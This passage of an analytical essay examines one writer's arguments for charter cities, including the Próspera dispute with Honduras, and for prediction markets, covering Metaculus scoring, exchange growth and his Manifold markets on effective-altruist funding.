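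Wagner replied that charter cities would be larger and have far more freedom to reform, and that a few zones, such as Shenzhen, had changed the world. The report supports his point about size. The World Bank studied only zones of up to 10 square kilometres, and the bigger ones tended to do better. Shenzhen's zone covered about 300. His point about freedom is harder to defend, because if a zone's rules have made little difference to its growth so far, it is not obvious that the power to write more of them would help. Still, night-time lights are a rough measure of growth, and Schukraft and Bernard considered the evidence weak.

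The Charter Cities Institute had estimated the benefits by assuming that a city grows faster than its host country by a fixed amount. If the country grew at 4 per cent a year and the city at 5.5 per cent, the institute's middle assumption, then after about 48 years incomes in the city would be double what they would otherwise have been. With an advantage of half a percentage point, the institute's pessimistic assumption, doubling would take about 145 years. The result depends almost entirely on the size of this advantage, which nobody has been able to observe. The institute found that promoting charter cities was about as cost-effective as Deworm the World, a highly rated health charity, under the middle assumption, and close to GiveDirectly under the pessimistic one.

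Schukraft and Bernard were more pessimistic. They set the median growth advantage at zero, with a small chance of a large one, and assumed it would fade by about 2 per cent a year. They also assumed that a successful campaign would create a charter city ten years sooner, and valued each doubling of a person's income at $60,000. Over 50 years, each dollar spent on the campaign would produce an expected $127 of benefit. Their threshold was $1,000, typical of the charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. They estimated a 5 per cent chance of exceeding it and a 40 to 50 per cent chance of a negative return, and warned readers not to take the model literally.

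The report put the cost of building a city at $500 million to $10 billion. Wagner answered that private investors would pay for construction in the hope of profit, while effective altruists would pay only for cheaper things such as publicity and coordination. This addresses the fear that charities would have to fund a city, but it does not improve the $127 figure, because the model already excluded construction and counted only advocacy and technical help.

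The model also leaves out the wider benefits, which Wagner finds the most inspiring part of the idea. Schukraft and Bernard thought these might well be larger than the direct benefits, but found no thorough argument that they were. They were unsure how much Shenzhen contributed to China's liberalisation, and noted that China had an enormous population and had started unusually far from a market economy. A leader who agrees to host a charter city probably believes in such reforms already, so its success may not change many minds. A charter city would also be a slow way to test policies, since it could need years of planning, a decade of construction and another decade before anyone could judge the results.

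Wagner agreed that the benefits were uncertain but thought a few charter cities should be tried to find out. The report proposed instead trying reforms in special zones laid over existing cities, which would be cheaper and give results sooner. Wagner's best argument against this comes from Romer: an empty site has no established interests to defend the old rules. But the host government and the developer would choose the founding council together, perhaps with seats for local people, and each would bring its own interests. Unless an empty site makes reform much easier, the cheaper zones look like the better experiment.

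### Low taxes as the main attraction

A commenter on the final script raised an objection that the video had missed. Rich people use schools, hospitals and research that taxes pay for. If they can then move to a charter city when their own taxes fall due, countries will have less to spend on them, and cities will compete to tax less. The same could happen with pollution.

Wagner agreed that some places are "socially-useless" tax havens, tentatively naming Monaco and the Cayman Islands. But Wagner argued that leaders in Dubai, South Korea and Guangzhou had set out to create broad growth and succeeded, and understood the Charter Cities Institute to be promoting that model. Wagner accepted that advocates might need to do much more to prevent abuse. On the race to the bottom, Wagner argued that the world already has almost 200 countries to coordinate and that charter cities, unlike countries,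 are not sovereign.

Another commenter replied that a new city can credibly promise low taxes but not good institutions, which depend on people, culture and long stability that a start-up town lacks. The commenter argued that even well-meaning founders would therefore end up competing on tax, and thought that generous exemptions were the real attraction of Itana too. This seems the stronger argument because it does not assume bad motives and Wagner's successful examples do not answer it, since foreigners did not found Dubai or the Guangdong zones on empty land to suit themselves.

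The commenter also mocked the script's praise for Próspera, a charter city in Honduras. Wagner had written that its legal system allows walkable, eco-friendly buildings that zoning rules in most American cities would forbid, but Honduras does not have American zoning rules.

### Próspera after the repeal

Próspera grew out of the same Honduran scheme that Romer disowned. The video presents it as a working example of legal innovation but doesn't mention that Honduras had repealed the law behind it in April 2022, almost two years earlier. A commenter on the draft had linked to an article about the repeal.

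Honduras Próspera's *Claimants' Memorial* (2025) gives the developer's side of a legal case against Honduras. In 2013 the country amended its constitution to allow semi-autonomous zones called ZEDEs, from the Spanish for employment and economic development zones. Próspera opened one on the Caribbean island of Roatán and later added land on the mainland. The company planned to earn money by developing land and charging residents for government services. It lists low taxes among the zone's attractions, and claims to have raised more than $166 million and created thousands of jobs. Próspera is still closer to a town than a city. Its original plan covered 58 acres, about a fortieth of the smallest area the Charter Cities Institute recommends.

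To protect investors from changes of government, the zone law guaranteed that they would keep their rights for at least ten years if Honduras repealed it. Honduras also signed a treaty promising Kuwaiti investors 50 years of stable rules, and the zone law gave everyone in a ZEDE the benefit of any better terms in such a treaty. Honduras Próspera therefore claims the same 50 years of protection.

Xiomara Castro won the presidency in late 2021 after promising to abolish the zones. Congress repealed the law the next year but never finished removing the zones from the constitution. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the system had been unconstitutional from the start. A LessWrong reader of Wagner's script had asked what would stop a court from overriding a charter city's laws in this way. Politicians had reshaped the court in 2012 to save the zones, and Castro's government may have reshaped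 it again to end them. The company says that her government had packed the court with allies.

The company took its case to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body that handles claims by foreign investors against states. It originally asked for $10.7 billion, the figure in Law360's *ICSID Tribunal Rejects Honduras' Objection To Island City Investors' $10B Claim* (2025). In October 2025 it asked the tribunal to restore its rights or award $1.63 billion, plus $1 million for moral damages. Reports still often use the old figure, as IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) does.

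The tribunal has ruled against Honduras on two procedural questions. In February 2025 it rejected Honduras's argument that the investors should have gone through the Honduran courts first. In March 2026, in ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), it refused to rule on new objections before hearing the rest of the case, including the objection that Próspera never set up its zone in accordance with the ZEDE law. Neither ruling settles whether Honduras broke its promises.

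Advocates had told Schukraft and Bernard that international law would keep the risk of confiscation acceptably low. Its protections did not save the ZEDE law, but they gave Próspera a claim large enough to make closing the zone expensive, and the company is still operating. That may reassure investors, but it is less encouraging for Wagner's hope that successful cities will win over other governments, since few leaders would want to host a city that could sue them for more than a billion dollars.

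Honduras left ICSID in 2024, but Castro's successor, Nasry Asfura, signed its convention on 6 March 2026 (ICSID, 2026). The return took effect on 16 August (El Heraldo, *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto*, 2026). Rejoining did not revive the zones, which Cruz (2026) described in September as "legally void" in *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*.

That month Próspera appointed its own civil prosecutor. Dagoberto Aspra, the attorney general, said the appointment had no proper basis in Honduran law. His office was preparing a response, Lopez (2026) reported in *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal*. The office then filed a complaint against two people linked to Próspera. The company asked for talks that would include the attorney general, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026).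 In October, Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), an article openly hostile to the zones, reported a new push to bring them back and protests against it.

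## Prediction markets and forecasting

Wagner hoped that some charter cities would use prediction markets to inform public decisions. When Wagner began writing about forecasting, no national government relied on such markets for anything important, and Wagner's longest comment on the subject is an attempt to work out why.

### Forecasts without a market

On Metaculus, thousands of users forecast future events by entering probabilities rather than trading. The site keeps score and uses machine learning to combine their answers into a single forecast, according to its *FAQ*. In 2026 Metaculus was also running a benchmark for AI forecasters and an index of threats to American democracy. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, had given the site $5.6 million by August 2022.

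A Metaculus forecaster enters a probability and earns points once the outcome is clear, without having to put up money or find someone to take the other side, as a market trader must. In the simplest version of the logarithmic scoring behind these points, someone who gives an event probability *q* scores ln *q* if it happens and ln(1 − *q*) if it does not. These scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. Someone who believes the chance is 70 per cent can expect about −0.61 by entering 70 per cent, −0.69 by entering 50 and −0.76 by entering 90, so forecasters get the best expected score by entering the probability they believe.

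Points are a weak incentive to do hard work. A skilled forecaster could earn far more by betting on sport, and the people who forecast a Russian invasion of Ukraine on Metaculus did so largely out of public spirit.

On their forum profile, Wagner mentions an interest in prediction markets but no position at Metaculus. In their published comments, they write as a user who likes the site's tools. In a comment from autumn 2021, Wagner took a Metaculus forecast for Virginia as a sign that the coming flu season would be about half as bad as usual, and wondered whether two mild winters in a row would lead to a severe one.

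In another comment, Wagner responded to a proposal that people forecast quantities instead of giving yes-or-no odds. Three pundits might all give a candidate a 91 per cent chance of winning, but one expects 50.67 per cent of the vote with very little uncertainty, another 54 per cent with more, and the third 58 per cent with a lot. If they publish those figures, readers can judge much better from the result who was right. Wagner thought this was too much mathematics to ask of people who post yearly predictions on a blog, and wanted other platforms to copy the Metaculus tool that lets users shape a probability distribution on screen. A bettor on the 2024 election could then sketch a guess about the popular vote, see what it implied for each party and bet on that.

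Wagner also suggested questions that Metaculus might ask about prediction markets. One was which country would first have more than $100 million a day of trading on legal platforms.

### Five explanations for a missing reform

Wagner wrote a long comment on a forecasting newsletter's review of 2021. American regulators had closed Intrade, an early prediction market, in 2013, and had just forced Polymarket out of the country. Wagner agreed that the United States had wasted forty years, but asked why other countries had not made more progress. China is ambitious, though a free market in forecasts may not suit a government that censors speech, but censorship doesn't explain the lack of progress in Taiwan, Singapore or Europe.

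Robin Hanson argues that elites everywhere share a culture and choose similar policies, which is why so many countries neglected nuclear power and handled covid the same way. Wagner found this "a bit conspiratorial". If Hanson is right, reformers have to change that culture, perhaps by expanding effective altruism until it has some influence on it, or work around it. They could advise governments outside the consensus, such as the Saudi monarchy, or build new institutions with cryptocurrency and charter cities.

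Wagner leaned more towards human nature as the explanation, suggesting that people may reject prediction markets wherever they meet them because the markets hold important people to their word and expose leaders' hypocrisy. Wagner compared this to healthcare, where clear prices would help patients but most people hate to see anyone weigh money against lives. If so, lobbying governments or companies first would be a mistake, since one leader who dislikes the idea can veto it. Wagner suggested starting with financial exchanges such as Kalshi and building on people's grudging tolerance of stock markets.

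Another possible reason is that nobody has really asked the other countries, because most advocates live in the United States or other English-speaking countries. A fairly cheap remedy would be to fund advocacy groups in places like Taiwan, India, Dubai and South Korea until one government accepts, after which the next should be easier to persuade.

Another possibility, which Wagner calls the null hypothesis, is that there is nothing special to explain. Governments make bad decisions all the time, reform is hard, and each country may have failed for its own reasons. In that case, the remedy is to try harder, and Wagner took some comfort from how small and poorly funded the movement was.

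The remaining possibility is that the product lacks something. Hanson has often said that the hardest part is finding a customer who will pay for the information. Wagner proposed making software that companies could easily run themselves, lowering fees, and keeping traders' stakes in a stock index fund. The index fund would matter most for questions that take years to resolve. Suppose an event is certain not to happen within five years, but a contract that pays $1 if it doesn't happen costs 90 cents. The buyer makes 11 per cent over the five years, while an index fund growing at 7 per cent a year would make 40 per cent. If the stake is kept in the fund, the buyer gets the fund's growth as well as the profit on the bet.

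The newsletter's author replied that every explanation had some truth to it and that ordinary incompetence and an unfinished product were the most plausible, but saw no reliable way to tell which explanation was right. In Britain, Dominic Cummings, chief adviser to Prime Minister Boris Johnson, pushed for prediction markets and forecasting tournaments in government. In the newsletter author's view, the only result was an inoffensive platform whose questions did not affect decisions. This is only one case, and from an English-speaking country, but it suggests that even an advocate at the top of government may not be enough. Paying for advocates in more capitals could therefore easily produce more platforms that nobody uses.

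Another commenter doubted that a probability alone is much use to a decision-maker, because the market price includes a guess about what that person will do. Even a rough model may be more helpful, since it lets them see how their choice would change the result. Lower fees would not fix this problem. Conditional markets are meant to, but they have the correlation problem Dynomight described.

### What happened when the exchanges grew

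The suggestion about Kalshi has been tested most clearly. Alexander reported in *Mantic Monday* that monthly trading on prediction markets had grown from millions of dollars to billions by early 2026. Trading of $3 billion a month averages $100 million a day, so the milestone in Wagner's proposed Metaculus question no longer looks remote. Much as Wagner had hoped, exchanges achieved this growth without persuading any government to use a market for policy.

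Most trading there is of little public use, however. Sport made up 81 per cent of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37 per cent of Polymarket's. Some of the rest was also trivial, including $686,000 on how often Elon Musk would tweet in a week. Alexander attributes the gap between the two companies to regulation. American regulators accept sports contracts but disapprove of contracts about wars, which Polymarket could offer because it had long operated offshore. He had promoted prediction markets for years, and regrets whatever he did to help gambling spread under their name.

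Alexander had also predicted that big, lightly regulated markets on world events would revolutionise society, and he admits that this doesn't seem to have happened. He doesn't think inaccurate prices are the reason. During protests in Iran, several thousand traders had put $6 million into a market on whether the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, would lose power by the end of the month. Alexander thought the market's estimate of 20 per cent was probably as good as anyone could make, but news reports on the protests did not mention it. Perhaps few people would act differently if the probability were 40 per cent instead of 20, or perhaps the exchanges offer markets on the wrong questions. The questions Alexander thinks people really disagree about include whether new housing policies will lower rents and whether selling chips to China will help it win the AI race. Such questions are slow to resolve,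 conditional on other events or hard to settle, and exchanges can make plenty of money from sport instead.

This growth weakens part of Wagner's argument, because it shows that ordinary people have no deep aversion to betting on events. But his point about human nature was mainly that markets embarrass leaders, and bets on football matches don't do that. The exchanges have found customers who pay to gamble, but they haven't solved the problem Hanson identified, because they still have few customers who pay for information. Wagner anticipated this, noting in the same comment that markets without a sponsor drift towards sport.

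Wagner's point about scarce funding looks weaker now. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a 2026 essay, puts effective altruists' spending on forecasting at close to $100 million and argues that this much money should have produced tangible gains. The essay describes people building platforms and hosting tournaments, so it may be weak evidence of what lobbying governments could achieve. One commenter on the LessWrong copy did name a gain. Many news outlets gave Hillary Clinton about a 99 per cent chance of winning before the 2016 election, and the commenter thinks outlets now publish more sensible odds, largely thanks to prediction markets, which many cite directly. Alexander found that most outlets still ignored the markets, so the improvement may be limited to elections.

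### Twenty bets on what effective altruists will fund

In the comment, Wagner also asked whether forecasters should put more effort into helping effective altruists make decisions than into changing governments. In March 2024 Wagner tried the former on a small scale. In *Wild animal welfare?*, Wagner (2024) announced twenty markets on Manifold, a site where people bet with a play currency called mana. Wagner subsidised the markets to attract traders. Eighteen are about whether a new cause area will receive at least $10 million from effective altruist funders between November 2023 and December 2029. The causes range from the welfare of farmed shrimp and insects to land value taxes, climate geoengineering, cryonics and work inspired by the idea that the universe is a simulation. The other two concern ways of giving money, and one of these is about whether a fund for long-term philanthropy will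 grow to $10 million.

In 2030 Wagner will add up the grants in public records and resolve each market. Grants from Open Philanthropy, GiveWell and several smaller funders count. Money from the Gates Foundation, Elon Musk or Peter Thiel does not, even if it goes to the same work. Wagner admits this boundary is fuzzy. The list of eligible funders includes Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that Thiel co-founded, but Wagner may have meant Founders Pledge, which advises donors. The dates are also slightly uncertain, because the individual markets cover grants from October 2023, a month earlier than the announcement.

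Other rules vary with the cause. Manifold's *Will Charter Cities / Affinity Cities / Network States get $10m+* covers new cities without special legal powers, as long as their culture or local government is unusual enough. An investment in such a city will count for less than a grant, since the investor hopes to get the money back, but Wagner has not set the discount. If Founders Fund does qualify, that discount could decide the market. Research counts in *Will wild-animal welfare interventions get $10m+ from EA funders before 2030?* only if it is specifically about wild animals. In *Will mass-movement political activism for AI regulation (such as "PauseAI") get $10m+*, a personal gift from one of Open Philanthropy's leaders would not count, even if they strongly hinted that the organisation approved.

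Wagner chose $10 million as a sign that a cause had moved beyond exploratory research and that people were building organisations and doing serious work. For comparison, they listed areas that had received more than this from Open Philanthropy alone over the previous decade, including land-use reform and forecasting. In reply to a commenter who objected to the threshold and later deleted the comment, Wagner conceded that $10 million was an easy target for some causes and would not make any of them as mainstream as AI safety or farmed animal welfare. They offered to add markets at $50 million or $100 million for causes that seemed almost certain to pass. But they would still consider it a big deal if Open Philanthropy doubled its land-use grants and gave half to supporters of a land value tax, and they would be astonished if studying the simulation hypothesis received $10 million.

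The reply is fair for the strangest causes. For the others, $10 million over about six years is only $1.6 million a year, and a single large grant could decide the outcome. The title of Wagner's post invites readers to predict which cause will "go mainstream", a much bigger change than the markets measure.

Few people have traded on these markets. *Will alcohol, tobacco, & sugar taxation get $10m+ from EA funders* had six traders in July 2025. The table compares three of the markets with a companion market, *Which three cause areas will get the most EA funding before 2030?*, as it stood on 31 October 2025.

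| Cause | Chance of $10 million | Traders | Source and date | Chance of being in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild-animal welfare | 71% | 8 | Manifold, 12 July 2025 | 31% |
| Alcohol, tobacco and sugar taxes | 70% | 6 | *Will alcohol, tobacco, & sugar taxation get $10m+ from EA funders*, 13 July 2025 | 20% |
| Charter cities and similar projects | 27% | 10 | Manifold, 7 March 2026 | 8% |

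The companion market lists all eighteen causes, and exactly three of them will win. If a winner counts as 1 and a loser as 0, the total is always 3, so the expected total is 3 as well:

*P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*₁₈ = 3, or 300 per cent.

That makes an average of about 17 per cent for each cause. The answers started at 50 per cent each, an impossible total of 900. Wagner bet each one down to 20 per cent, for a total of 360, and promised not to trade again in any of these markets. By 31 October 2025, after bets from 26 traders, the prices added up to 315 per cent. The prices, number of traders and volume in *Which three cause areas will get the most EA funding before 2030?* had been the same on 13 September, so nobody had traded for seven weeks.

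The extra 15 points are an error that anyone could, in principle, profit from. A trader who bought one "no" share in every cause would pay 14.85 mana and be sure to get 15 back, since fifteen causes must lose. But the trader would wait more than four years for a gain of 1 per cent, and buying the shares would raise their price.

The leading causes were mass campaigns for AI regulation (38 per cent) and the prevention of S-risks, or risks of suffering on an enormous scale (34 per cent). Wagner's favourite reforms did badly, with land value taxes at 10 per cent, new voting methods at 9 per cent and charter cities at 8 per cent.

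A funder should be careful with these numbers, partly because small bets can change them a lot. *Prediction tournament*, a guide to some earlier Manifold markets on cause areas, warns that this happens when a market is new. In a simplified version of Manifold's system, a pool holds 250 "yes" and 250 "no" shares, and the software keeps the product of the two numbers constant. The price starts at 50 per cent. If someone bets 100 mana on "yes", the pool ends up with 350 "no" shares and about 179 "yes" shares, and the price rises to 350/529, or 66 per cent. Manifold was offering newcomers 1,000 mana to start trading, while the total amount bet in each of the three markets in the table was under 300 mana.

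A bigger problem is that the markets predict what funders will do, which may have little bearing on what they should do. In a LessWrong comment, Wagner argued that political constraints keep Open Philanthropy away from some promising work, and he wanted new funders to take up neglected causes, including charter cities, geoengineering and cryonics. If he is right, a low price may reflect funders' fear of bad publicity rather than doubts about the cause. A funder that avoided charter cities because of the 27 per cent forecast would only be copying what traders expect other funders to do, and would help make the forecast come true.

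The large differences, such as that between 71 and 27 per cent, probably do contain some information, because eight people who care enough to bet on wild-animal welfare are likely to know something about the field. The difference between 8 and 10 per cent is meaningless at this level of trading. Wagner also had in mind a more modest use that suits the markets better. A high price for a cause that hardly anyone works on could encourage somebody to start a project there. But a price may reflect only six traders, so that person could ask Open Philanthropy whether it was interested before quitting a job.
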